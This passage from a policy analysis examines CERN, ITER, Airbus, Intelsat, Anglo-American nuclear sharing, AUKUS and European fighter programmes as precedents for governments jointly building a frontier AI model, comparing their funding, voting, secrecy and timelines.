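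Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite such differences, since we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. The NPT divides the world into a few states that may have nuclear weapons and many that may not, and critics complain that chip clubs create a similar division. Belfield expects large importers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the restrictions. The IAEA softened the NPT's division by giving its members access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency would have to offer something as valuable, such as computing power or assured access to good models, and American companies control most of both.

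## Whether CERN, ITER, Airbus and Intelsat are good models for AI

Governments wrote the nuclear agreements to restrain a technology, but supporters of a joint frontier model look to projects in which governments built something together. Besides CERN and Airbus, they most often cite ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and Intelsat, which set up the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The four raised money and divided work so differently that a "CERN for AI" would be a very different institution from an "Airbus for AI".

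### CERN

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists left for better-equipped American laboratories, and in 1949 scientists in several countries proposed a shared European laboratory. In June 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution supporting regional laboratories at UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi then toured Europe to win over governments. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and the full treaty establishing CERN took effect in September 1954 with twelve members.

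Seifert, who supports a CERN for AI, thinks the United States backed the plan for CERN because a laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany into Europe and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. This account of American motives is uncertain, because Seifert calls his own essay near-propaganda and based it on about twenty hours of research. The evidence for American technical help is clearer. *CERN, the US and the W* (Crease, 2004) describes how physicists at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, were discussing improvements to CERN's planned accelerator when they found a much better way to focus the beam. Both laboratories then built machines on this principle and exchanged staff and information. A coalition that wants to rival OpenAI or Google can't expect similar help from them.

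CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives each member one vote in the governing council, however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years. For 2026 CERN asked its 25 members for 1.23 billion Swiss francs, of which Germany owes 20.4%, Britain 15.1%, France 13.0% and Estonia 0.2%. The total is roughly 3% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute this year.

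Large contributors do have extra weight on some financial questions. CERN's finance committee could make a recommendation on the *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) only if a majority of the members voting supported it and the members in favour paid at least 51% of contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5%, so they would need one more member that contributes about as much as Hungary to block a recommendation.

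The convention also bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Staff may not take instructions from any government. Most of the work happens at one main site, where physicists from many countries use the same machines.

Governments that pay into a joint project usually want contracts for their own companies in return. Fair return is the rule that these contracts should be in proportion to what each government pays. CERN applies a mild version. It divides each member's share of the value of supply contracts by its share of the budget, so a country that pays 10% and wins 8% scores 0.8. In CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, 18 of the 25 members score below 1 for the year from March 2026, including Germany and Britain, the two largest contributors. CERN can reserve some tenders for companies from countries with low scores,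 but it doesn't guarantee any country a quota. Governments seem to accept this because their physicists can use the accelerators.

CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, and its much larger Proton Synchrotron followed in November 1959, six months before a similar machine at Brookhaven. But physicists using the American machine made most of the important discoveries. *The shifting balance of power in experimental particle physics* (Irvine, Martin and colleagues, 1986) compared the two machines by counting papers in 11 journals and citations to them, and by interviewing 182 physicists. Between 1961 and 1964, CERN's machine produced more than twice as many papers, but the average American paper received four times as many citations a year. Crease attributes the Americans' success to their longer experience of organising and managing research. A joint AI developer could likewise get enough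 compute but take years to learn to use it as well as its rivals do.

Europe eventually overtook the United States. In 1964, papers from American accelerators received 78% of the field's citations and papers from western European accelerators received 19%. By 1984, Europe had 62% and the United States 31%. Irvine and colleagues date the change to around 1978, and CERN confirmed it in 1983 by finding the W boson, a particle that American physicists had expected to find first. CERN was only partly responsible, because the European figures include a German laboratory in Hamburg and the United States had spread its money thinly among several laboratories.

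### ITER

ITER began in 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to develop fusion energy together. According to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, the United States left in 1998 because of the cost and returned in 2003, and the partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build. They signed a treaty in 2006. The members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States.

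ITER's members contribute mostly components. Each has a domestic agency that hires manufacturers and delivers the finished parts to France. According to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, the EU covers about 45% of construction costs and the other six members cover about 9% each. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) weights votes by contribution, but requires members to agree unanimously on the director-general, the total budget, any change in how they share costs, and the admission of new members.

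This is a much stricter form of fair return than CERN's, because each country knows in advance which parts its industry will make. For example, Japan makes the outer targets of the reactor's divertor, which removes heat and waste from the bottom of the chamber. The EU makes the inner targets and supporting bodies, and Russia makes the domes. A Chinese-led consortium assembles them before they go to France. The arrangement does spread skills. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that the world made about 15 tonnes a year of one superconducting wire before ITER, and that nine suppliers in six member countries raised this to a peak of 100 tonnes.

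ITER has been slow. The members first planned to start the reactor in 2016, then in 2019, 2020 and 2025. They now expect research to begin in 2034 and the first experiments with full fusion fuel in 2039. A 2001 design was supposed to cost €5 billion. The European Court of Auditors now reports an estimate of €25.8 billion for the EU's part alone, including €4.6 billion added during 2024.

The new plan would also keep the project going until 2059, but the treaty ends in 2042 and the members can extend it only to 2052. They have adopted the plan as a working basis without formally approving it.

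Some of the delay would have happened under any treaty. The pandemic disrupted suppliers, cooling pipes cracked, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly. But reviewers also criticised how the members had organised the work. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported that one committee called ITER's leadership "weak" and found that the central staff did not treat the domestic agencies' success as their own. A later review praised a new director-general but found that trust between the two sides was "still not deep", according to Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats*.

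ITER has done better since. Barabaschi, its current director-general, says it completed all the work planned for 2024 and stayed within budget. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that by July 2026 ITER had installed six of the reactor's nine main sections, the sixth almost six months early. The work is early only against a schedule that had just been extended by nine years, but the improvement suggests that management matters as well as the treaty.

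### Airbus

In September 1967 France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop a large airliner, the A300. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted the aircraft would sell, but the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed and made the wings largely at its own risk. In December 1970 a French and a German company formed Airbus Industrie. A Spanish company joined in 1971, and British Aerospace bought a 20% share in 1979. The project survived the British government's withdrawal partly because a British company still expected to make money.

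Airbus Industrie designed and sold aircraft but left most manufacturing to its owners. Britain made the wings, Germany much of the fuselage, France the cockpit and centre section, and Spain the tailplane. Workers in Toulouse assembled them. Each owner negotiated a price for its own part and kept its real costs secret, so nobody knew exactly what an aircraft cost to build.

The partners fixed this by merging most of their businesses in 2000 and making Airbus a single company the following year, but national habits persisted. In 2006 engineers found that wiring from Hamburg didn't fit the new A380 because the German and French design teams used incompatible versions of the same software. The problem helped delay the aircraft by about two years.

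Governments financed much of the development with launch loans, which Airbus repaid from the sale of each aircraft. The governments therefore bore much of the risk that a model would sell badly, but Airbus still had to find customers. The A300 carried its first passengers in May 1974 and sold so poorly that Airbus once went more than a year without an order. Its breakthrough in the United States came in 1978, when Eastern Air Lines ordered 23 A300s after trying four. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003.

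By then the United States was objecting to the loans. In 1992 the two sides had agreed to limit them to a third of a new aircraft's development cost, but the United States abandoned that agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The EU complained about American support for Boeing in return, and both won their cases. In 2019 the WTO allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and in 2020 it allowed the EU to put them on $4 billion of American goods. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

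### Intelsat

Intelsat is the only one of the four that the leading country started and at first controlled. In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company, to handle America's international satellite communications. Two years later the United States and ten other countries signed an interim agreement to jointly own a satellite network. Each member's share depended on its expected use of the network, which gave Comsat 61%. Votes were proportional to shares, and Comsat also managed the system, so the other members could do nothing important without Comsat.

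Intelsat moved quickly because most of the technology already existed. The American company Hughes built the first satellite, Early Bird, and NASA launched it in April 1965, eight months after the Intelsat agreement. By July 1969 the network covered the whole world except the polar regions.

The other members accepted American control partly because the interim agreement committed everyone to negotiate a permanent agreement, which they reached in 1971. From then on, each member's share changed every year with its actual use, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. An international staff gradually took over management from Comsat. As other countries made more calls by satellite, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s.

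The United States made concessions over Intelsat for a reason that may not apply to AI. An international call needs equipment at both ends, so an American satellite network was worth little unless foreign telephone authorities built ground stations and connected to it. An American AI company can earn most of its money at home and doesn't need other governments in the same way, though it may want to build data centres in their countries.

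In 2001 Intelsat's member governments turned it into a private company. Private satellite operators and undersea fibre cables had weakened the case for a government-owned network, and the US Congress had pushed for the change. A small treaty organisation remained to protect service to poorer countries.

### Comparing the four

The table counts years to a first result from the first formal agreement between governments, which for CERN is the provisional agreement of 1952.

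| | CERN | ITER | Airbus | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic research in particle physics | Show that fusion can work as a source of energy | Sell airliners | Run a global satellite network |
| Members | 12 states at first, 25 now | The EU and six other countries | Companies from France, Germany, Spain and Britain | 11 countries at first, over 140 by 2001 |
| Money | Cash, based on national income | Mostly components | Company capital and repayable government loans | Investment in proportion to use |
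| Voting | One vote per state, with a contribution test on some financial matters | Weighted by contribution, with unanimity on major questions | By ownership, with broad agreement on major decisions | Weighted by share; no member above 40% after 1973 |
| Division of work | One main site and competitive tenders | Each member builds agreed parts | Each country makes certain sections | Contractors build satellites; members run ground stations |
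| Secrecy | Publishes its results | Publishes after time to protect inventions | Keeps trade secrets | Ordinary commercial confidentiality |
| Years to first result | 5 | 28, if it starts in 2034 | 7 | Less than 1 |
| Broke a monopoly? | Helped to end the American lead in its field | No | Yes, ended American dominance of large airliners | No, it nearly was one |

Airbus is the only one of the four projects that broke into a market against established companies, which makes it the best precedent for a rival AI developer. CERN is a better precedent for a research institute. Intelsat resembles an American-led bloc that members expect to become more equal. ITER is useful mainly as a warning about dividing work among countries.

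### How many model generations would pass

AI moves much faster than any of these fields. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-5 in August 2025, an average of one numbered generation about every 26 months. This understates the pace, because developers release major improvements between numbered versions. Belfield expects the leading companies to do frontier training runs once or twice a year, and calculates that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, two generations earlier.

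The next table shows how many generations would pass during each project if a new one arrived every 26 months or every year.

| Project and milestone | Dates | Years | Generations, one every 26 months | Generations, one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's first satellite | 1964–1965 | Under 1 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| Intelsat's global coverage | 1964–1969 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| CERN's first accelerator | 1952–1957 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
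| Airbus's first passengers | 1967–1974 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| CERN's first world-class accelerator | 1952–1959 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Europe's lead in particle physics | 1952–1978 | 26 | 12 | 26 |
| ITER's first research | 2006–2034 | 28 | 13 | 28 |
| ITER's first full fusion fuel | 2006–2039 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| Airbus delivers more than Boeing | 1967–2003 | 36 | 17 | 36 |

Supporters of a joint model can reply that most of this time went into tunnels, magnets and aircraft factories. A new AI developer can rent chips and start from published research. DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI both started in 2023 and had models close to the best by early 2025. Tan and colleagues want results from a small team in three months, and even Leicht's much larger project aims for a frontier model in about two years.

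This answer works well for construction but less well for decisions. DeepSeek and xAI each had one wealthy founder who could order chips without asking anyone, while CERN's members needed more than two years to get from a provisional agreement to a treaty in force. They still decide slowly. In May 2026 they asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on the next large accelerator, which they hope to make by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). A frontier AI developer might train two or three new models in that time.

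CERN can take its time because its equipment lasts. Its first accelerator ran for 33 years, and the Proton Synchrotron still works. Airbus could also survive a slow start, since an airliner sells for decades and Boeing took years to replace each of its models. But an AI model can lose its advantage within a year or two, so a late joint model would have less time to earn back its costs, and its owners would already be paying for the next one.

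### When research has commercial value

CERN competed with American laboratories for discoveries and Nobel Prizes, but nobody was selling those discoveries commercially, which made sharing easy. CERN's own members showed how much this mattered in 1958, when they refused to apply the same model to fusion energy. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses archives to examine why they refused.

CERN's managers wanted to study fusion with Euratom, the new European atomic energy body, partly to give their accelerator engineers work once the Proton Synchrotron was finished. France and Italy were behind in fusion and liked the idea. Britain was ahead, had military secrets to protect and did not want to strengthen Euratom, which it had refused to join. Its representatives warned of patent problems and insisted that CERN only review existing research. The resulting study group did not recommend a joint laboratory,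 and by 1959 CERN's own leaders thought CERN should avoid a field with commercial and strategic significance.

Britain then built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford, under John Adams, the CERN engineer who had led the study group. British self-interest was one cause, but Hof also points to competition for research money and disagreement about CERN's purpose. Still, governments that were successfully sharing one big laboratory would not share another when the research promised profit and power. The same could happen with AI. France has Mistral to protect, for example, and a country with a stronger developer would have more to lose by sharing its methods.

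Europe eventually built a joint fusion reactor, which opened at Culham in 1983. By then fusion had proved much harder than people had hoped in 1958, and no country had a lead that was close to making money. Advocates of a joint AI project could argue that most middle powers are already in this position, because none of them has a frontier model to protect. That is a fair point, and a reason to start with countries that don't have a large national champion.

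Airbus shows that states can work together in a commercial market if their companies share the profits. But it entered a market where customers wanted a second supplier. Even airlines that preferred Boeing could negotiate better prices because Airbus was an alternative. Businesses that use AI, by contrast, can already choose among several American and Chinese developers, and many get open-weight models for free.

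American companies would probably complain about subsidies, as Boeing did. The legal risk may be smaller for AI, because the WTO's subsidy rules cover goods and have no equivalent for services such as online access to a model. But Washington could raise tariffs on other goods or restrict chip sales without winning a case first. Either might hurt sooner than the Airbus dispute did, since the WTO took fifteen years to authorise American tariffs.

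### Publishing and keeping secrets

CERN's duty to publish is a poor model for an AI project that aims to compete. A joint developer that published its methods would give them to OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which have more compute to use them. Publication could also help people misuse dangerous models. The case against publishing is weaker for a public institute that studies safety or builds tools for science, where wide use may be the purpose.

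Hoos and Irgens do not list open publication among the reasons for CERN's success. A more secretive institution could keep most of the features they do list, but it would have to restrict one of them, the movement of researchers in and out. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company could reliably stop organised cybercriminals or a disloyal employee from stealing its models. Theft would be even harder to prevent at a laboratory whose staff came from a dozen governments and regularly went back to them.

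ITER's members compromise by publishing scientific results after a reasonable time, so that inventors can first apply for patents or other protection. An AI developer could likewise keep its newest methods private and release older methods and model weights. This would give the public something in return for its money, though outside researchers would always be working with the previous generation.

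### Parts from a rival

A joint AI developer would need American chips. Supporters can point out that Airbus also depended on the United States, since the A300 flew with General Electric engines. General Electric sold to Boeing's rivals as readily as Nvidia sells to OpenAI's rivals, and Airbus succeeded without making its own engines.

General Electric still needed the US government's permission, however, and in 1972 the government blocked it from developing a new engine with the French company Snecma because part of the technology came from an American bomber. Presidents Richard Nixon and Georges Pompidou discussed the project when they met in 1973, and it then went ahead on condition that the Americans built the sensitive core. The engine later powered many of the Airbus A320s that took customers from Boeing. If the US government had kept blocking the engine, Airbus might have struggled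 to compete.

Europe was less successful with satellites. France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie and needed an American rocket to launch it. The United States agreed to launch it only if they didn't use it commercially, in competition with Intelsat. NASA launched it in 1974 on those terms, and the experience helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A coalition that relied on Nvidia chips could face similar conditions on how it used its model, and chips are harder to replace than rockets were.

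ITER's members depend on each other in a different way. The EU has imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022, but Russia still has a role in ITER, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September. ITER has turned to Japan and Russia for most of the 48 extra microwave generators its new design needs to heat the fuel. The EU's agency has offered to make up to 16 of them instead, to strengthen European industry.

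Russia has kept delivering parts for ITER, and *38th ITER Council* (ITER Organization, 2026) reports that all seven members, including China and the United States, attended the council meeting. But each member supplies parts that the others need, and none can finish the reactor alone. The United States, by contrast, could finish a frontier model without a coalition of middle powers. The coalition could get the same mutual restraint only by pooling its members' control of chokepoints.

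### Competition for staff

CERN attracted physicists with machines they couldn't find elsewhere. An accelerator that opened in 1971 had no American equivalent, so many Americans came to Geneva to use it. A joint AI laboratory would have trouble attracting researchers this way, because its competitors own the best-equipped laboratories. It would also have to compete on pay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million each, about two-thirds of what Italy is due to pay CERN this year.

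Even CERN worried about losing staff. In 1958 a British adviser predicted that they would be "lured away" as the accelerator neared completion, unless CERN gave them fusion research or "some other attractive toy". Two years later Adams was preparing to leave for Culham. An AI laboratory would face the same problem whenever a large training run ended or a government delayed funding for the next one.

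ITER's rules would make recruitment even harder. The organisation hires people for up to five years at a time and tries to spread posts among members according to what they contribute. This may be acceptable for fusion, where careers are long and the work is unusual. But if an AI developer passed over a good candidate because another country was due a post, a company would soon hire that person.

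Supporters can reasonably reply that some researchers would accept less money to work near home or on a public mission, and that a joint laboratory could pay more than a government normally does. Airbus avoided civil-service pay because the aerospace companies that owned it hired most of the engineers themselves. A public company for AI could do the same, though ministers would have to defend the salaries to voters.

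### Rules worth copying

Some of CERN's financial rules would suit an AI coalition, even if CERN's openness wouldn't. A member that falls far enough behind on its payments normally loses its vote. A state that joins late has to contribute to past capital spending, which reduces what the other members owe. Suppose ten members had split the $100 billion cost of data centres equally and an eleventh wanted to join. A full catch-up payment would be about $9.1 billion, which would save each of the ten $0.91 billion. This rule would give governments less reason to wait for others to take the risk first.

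CERN also lets members choose which programmes to support beyond the basic one. The council can set a minimum period of participation and a spending limit for each optional programme, and cannot later change either if a participating member objects. A joint AI laboratory could use similar rules to secure several years of funding for one model without asking every member to accept an open-ended bill. Governments that wanted only a shared testing centre or a model for science could pay for that alone.

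CERN's rule of one vote per state would be harder to keep in an AI company. CERN's members mostly decide on scientific programmes and budgets, while the owners of an AI company would have to choose between products and respond to competitors within weeks. They would also spend perhaps a hundred times as much, and Germany is unlikely to pay $100 billion and accept the same say as Estonia. Intelsat's voting rules fit better, because a member's influence would rise with its use of the system and no member could dominate.

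Contributions in kind may work better for AI than they have for ITER. A fusion magnet has to fit parts from other countries exactly, but an hour of computing on a standard chip is much the same in Finland as in Japan. Members could therefore contribute time in their own data centres, as Abecassis and colleagues suggest, provided they bought compatible equipment and fast enough connections. They would have ITER's difficulties if they also gave each country its own part of the model to build. A central team would need to control the design and have enough cash to replace a contribution that arrived late.

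## Whether small-group agreements on sensitive technology are good models for AI

CERN publishes its results, and Airbus sells to airlines almost everywhere. If AI models become good enough at hacking or weapons design to threaten governments, those governments may not let frontier AI spread so freely. Agreements in which a few states shared a technology while keeping it from others might then be better precedents than CERN or Airbus. The United States was the strongest partner in several of these agreements, as it would be in one on AI.

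### British–American nuclear sharing

In 1941 Britain knew more than the United States about how to build an atomic bomb. When President Franklin Roosevelt suggested working together that October, British officials responded coolly, partly because they wanted to protect their lead. Within a year the American effort had become far larger, and in January 1943 American officials sharply restricted what they told the British.

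Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. They agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, and that each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or share information about it. Churchill also let the American president decide how far Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. In return, British scientists joined the American project, including about two dozen at its weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. In 1944 the two leaders signed a memo that promised to continue full collaboration after the war.

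These promises barely outlasted Roosevelt, who died in April 1945. American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 memo because someone had misfiled it, and few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which ended the exchange of atomic secrets with every other country. In a study cited by Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can damage decision-making and the trust that cooperation needs. Secrecy damaged both in this case, although Congress might have passed the law anyway, since a British physicist had just confessed to spying for the Soviet Union.

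Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one off the Australian coast in October 1952 and its first successful megaton-class hydrogen bomb in November 1957. The United States amended its law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) covers much more than bomb designs. The United States and Britain agreed to exchange secrets about defence plans, training, enemy weapons, delivery systems and military reactors. The United States would also sell Britain a complete submarine reactor, with enough enriched uranium to run it for ten years. Neither country could give the other a finished weapon, and neither could pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission. If one country used the other's secrets to make an invention,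 it had to hand over the patent rights in the other's territory.

Later changes to the treaty still had to go before Congress. When the governments extended it in May 1959, the prime minister told Parliament that the new text had to lie before Congress for sixty days (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Anglo-American Agreement*, 1959). The treaty is still in force, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) lists amendments up to July 2024. The latest amendment removed the expiry date from the provisions on materials and equipment, which the two countries previously had to renew.

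### Whether Britain's bombs earned it access

Supporters of a joint frontier model could conclude from this history that a country gets access to American technology by showing that it can manage without it. The 1958 law supports them, because it allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own atomic weapons. The treaty's preamble uses the same words about both countries. Within a year the United States also signed agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey. None of them had tested a bomb, and all got much less than Britain.

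The timing fits less well. Britain tested its first bomb almost six years before the treaty and got only limited cooperation in between. In October 1957, about two weeks before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test, President Dwight Eisenhower promised to seek a change in the law. The test may have helped persuade Congress, but it cannot explain the promise.

A more immediate cause was Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched three weeks earlier. It convinced many Americans that they were falling behind and should pool their science with allies. Britain had other things to offer. It had hosted American bombers since 1948 and had agreed in 1957 to accept American missiles. Its scientists had worked with the Americans during the war, and the two countries' intelligence agencies already shared a great deal.

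France tested a bomb in February 1960 and was also a member of NATO, but it did not get an agreement like Britain's. Congress had in effect chosen a condition that Britain already met. Nuclear capability seems to have been necessary for the fullest access, but it was not enough unless Washington also trusted the alliance and wanted help at the time. We can't tell from a single success how much each of these factors mattered.

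Even if the lesson holds, it would be hard to apply to AI. Almost twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement, long enough for OpenAI to release five numbered generations of models at its past pace. Britain's early bombs remained useful throughout, but the model a coalition built to qualify for cooperation could be obsolete before Washington agreed to anything. American companies already sell access to their models abroad, so a coalition would mainly be bargaining for what customers don't get, such as model weights, training methods or a promise of continued supply.

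Sharing secrets also gives more people a chance to leak them. Klaus Fuchs, one of the British scientists at Los Alamos, passed bomb designs to Moscow. In another study that Hatz reviews, Ord concludes from Soviet spying that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would leave rivals close behind. An American developer could reasonably ask whether each new partner government would make leaks more likely.

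### AUKUS and the rules on sharing military technology

AUKUS, a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021, is a more recent attempt to widen this kind of trust. Under Pillar 1, Australia will get nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar 2 covers other advanced technology, including AI, and its supporters hoped it would produce results much sooner than the submarines.

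The three governments began Pillar 2 with four priorities: undersea technology, cyber, AI and autonomy, and quantum technology. In 2022 they added hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing. The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS Pillar II is failing in its mission* criticises the governments for choosing technologies before deciding what military problems they should solve.

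The clearest achievement is a change to American export rules. Companies had long needed an American licence for most transfers of military parts, designs or advice to Britain and Australia. Since September 2024 approved organisations in the three countries have been able to make many of these transfers without one. More than 700 British and Australian organisations had joined by December 2025, when the United States finalised the exemption, according to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

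The exemption has large gaps. The department compared recent licence requests for the two countries with its list of excluded technologies and found that about 18% would still need a licence. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, so the remaining delay may be tolerable for many companies. But the list includes some technical data on submersible vessels, and the department kept that restriction even though one company complained that it would disrupt both pillars.

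Goods also remain under American control after they cross the border. If a British company builds a product from American technical data it got through the exemption, it generally needs the US government's permission to sell that product outside the three countries. A similar rule for AI would severely limit a British developer that wanted to build on an American model and export the result. The exemption applies to military goods and does not give Britain or Australia a right to use commercial frontier models.

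Other allies can't easily join. When one commenter asked the US Department of State to include Canada in the exemption, the department replied that Congress had authorised the exemption only for Britain and Australia. Canada has its own older arrangement with different terms. A coalition that hoped to start with two or three states and add others later would need a more flexible legal basis.

Companies have also been slow to use the exemption. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026) notes that Australian and US ministers encouraged more practical use in December 2025. ExecutiveGov reported that in June 2026 the partners backed steps to shorten the excluded list. Sophia Gaston, a foreign-policy specialist, told the UK Parliament that politics was the biggest obstacle to further progress and that cultural barriers also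 remained. Officials who have spent their careers protecting secrets may continue to withhold them even when the law allows sharing.

### What AUKUS has delivered

The most relevant result for AI is software for hunting submarines. In July 2025, an Australian patrol aircraft used jointly developed algorithms for the first time to analyse signals from all three countries' sonar buoys. The Australian Department of Defence says the algorithms can locate and identify submarines faster than human operators alone. The partners have also controlled each other's drones from opposite sides of the Pacific, compared eight quantum clocks and flown a first joint hypersonic test.

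These are small, specialised projects with modest funding. In July 2026 Australia awarded A$6.2 million to three companies in an AUKUS competition for maritime technology, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). That is less than the cost of an hour of OpenAI's planned computing this year. Defence algorithms don't need frontier budgets, so their success is weak evidence about whether the same countries could train a frontier model together.

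Pillar 2 got its first "signature project" only in May 2026. The partners will develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for underwater drones and begin delivering this equipment in 2027. The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) says each country will first build its own equipment to fit the others' drones, and joint production will come later. This is a sensible way to avoid ITER's troubles with matching parts, because a country can deliver something useful even if a partner is late. Australian Defence Magazine's *Government unveils AUKUS Pillar 2 payloads* (2026) reported that Australia was due to show some of this work at an exercise in San Diego in October.

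The British House of Commons Defence Committee concluded in April 2026 that progress on AUKUS Pillar 2 had been "inadequate" and that it was "rapidly losing credibility", according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). The committee wanted the governments to stop adding partners until the original three had tangible results. In its press release, *AUKUS*, it also criticised barriers that keep skilled workers from moving between the countries, and suggested a special visa. At an earlier hearing, its members complained that industry still didn't know what the governments wanted to buy, according to UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*.

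The United States Studies Centre blames a lack of dedicated money and staff. The governments took three years to decide to fund Pillar 2 from existing programmes, and Britain's defence ministry replaced its entire Pillar 2 team. Pillar 1, by contrast, got a new Australian agency with more than 550 employees. The Centre accepts that some progress may be secret, which makes Pillar 2 hard for outsiders to judge.

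Bryce Barros's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2026) suggests a better test. The partners should agree on a military problem, check whether existing equipment can solve it, and then measure how long a new solution takes to reach the troops. An AI coalition could similarly count how many hospitals or ministries use its systems instead of how many meetings and demonstrations it has held.

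AUKUS also survived a change of government in Washington. In 2025 the Pentagon began a review that surprised lawmakers and allied leaders, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth counterparts praise AUKUS commitment after arrangement survives Pentagon review* (2025). President Trump endorsed the result, saying "full steam ahead", as the US Air Force's *Hegseth Hosts AUKUS Meeting With Australia, U.K. Counterparts* records. Australia and Britain kept their agreement, but for about six months they could not be sure they would.

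### Two fighter programmes

Two groups of middle powers are developing advanced fighter aircraft without the United States as a partner. Britain, Italy and Japan announced the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022. France and Germany began the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined two years later. Both projects combine a crewed fighter with drones and software but divide authority very differently.

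| | GCAP: Britain, Italy, Japan | FCAS: France, Germany, Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the fighter's design | Edgewing, a company with three equal owners | Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale |
| Who shares the work | BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japanese industry, through Edgewing | About a third for each country; Airbus represents both Germany and Spain |
| Planned entry into service | 2035 | 2040 or later |
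| Position in early 2026 | Design continuing; costs rising sharply | No agreement to build a test aircraft |

GCAP's members shared the leading posts. The three governments set up an intergovernmental office by treaty, and the companies founded Edgewing in 2025 to take charge of the design. Both are based in England, but the office's first chief executive was Japanese and Edgewing's was Italian.

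This hasn't ended disputes. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister accused Britain of holding back technology from its partners. By early 2026 the Italian government's estimate of its own development costs had risen from €6 billion to €18.6 billion. GCAP is better structured than FCAS, but it has not yet produced an aircraft.

Dassault leads work on the FCAS fighter but has only about a third of the work, while Airbus has the German and Spanish shares. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, argued that a company can't lead a project if it can't choose its own suppliers. Airbus wanted Dassault to keep to the agreed division of work. The partners missed their target of deciding by the end of 2025 whether to build a test aircraft. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, questioned whether France and Germany needed the same fighter, since France wants one that can carry nuclear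 weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

Dassault is hard to bargain with because it can credibly claim that it could build a fighter alone. France left an earlier European fighter project in 1985 over similar disagreements, and Dassault then built the Rafale. So although capability helped Britain get American nuclear secrets, it can also make a partner less willing to share. By contrast, none of GCAP's members had recently built a comparable aircraft alone, and each needed the others' money.

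A joint AI developer would face Dassault's problem if it gave the lead to a national champion such as Mistral and promised equal work to everyone else. The founders could avoid this by creating a new company with its own technical leadership, as GCAP has done and Leicht proposes for AI. They should also check early that they want the same product. A model for secret military work and one for schools may share a base, but their owners will disagree about security, release and who gets the scarce computing time.

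### The EU–US Trade and Technology Council

In 2021, after several years of trade disputes, the EU and the United States created a much looser arrangement, the Trade and Technology Council, to coordinate policy. Senior officials met six times between September 2021 and April 2024, supported by ten working groups.

On AI, the council produced a joint plan for measuring trustworthiness and risk, and a list of shared definitions. These help regulators understand each other but did not commit the two sides to common rules, and the EU wrote its AI Act alone. On semiconductors, the two sides agreed to warn each other about shortages and exchange information on subsidies, to reduce the risk of outbidding each other for the same factories.

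The council was probably most useful after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American and European officials already met regularly, so they could quickly align their export controls on chips and other technology. They had a shared opponent and a clear task. They made much less progress on disputes with each other, such as the one over American steel tariffs.

The council had no treaty, budget or permanent staff, and depended on leaders being willing to keep meeting. It lapsed after the Trump administration, which preferred tariffs and direct deals, took office in January 2025. The EU's large market made it an important partner but gave it no way to keep the council going. The Technology Prosperity Deals have the same weakness because they also rely on political promises.

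### Science between rivals

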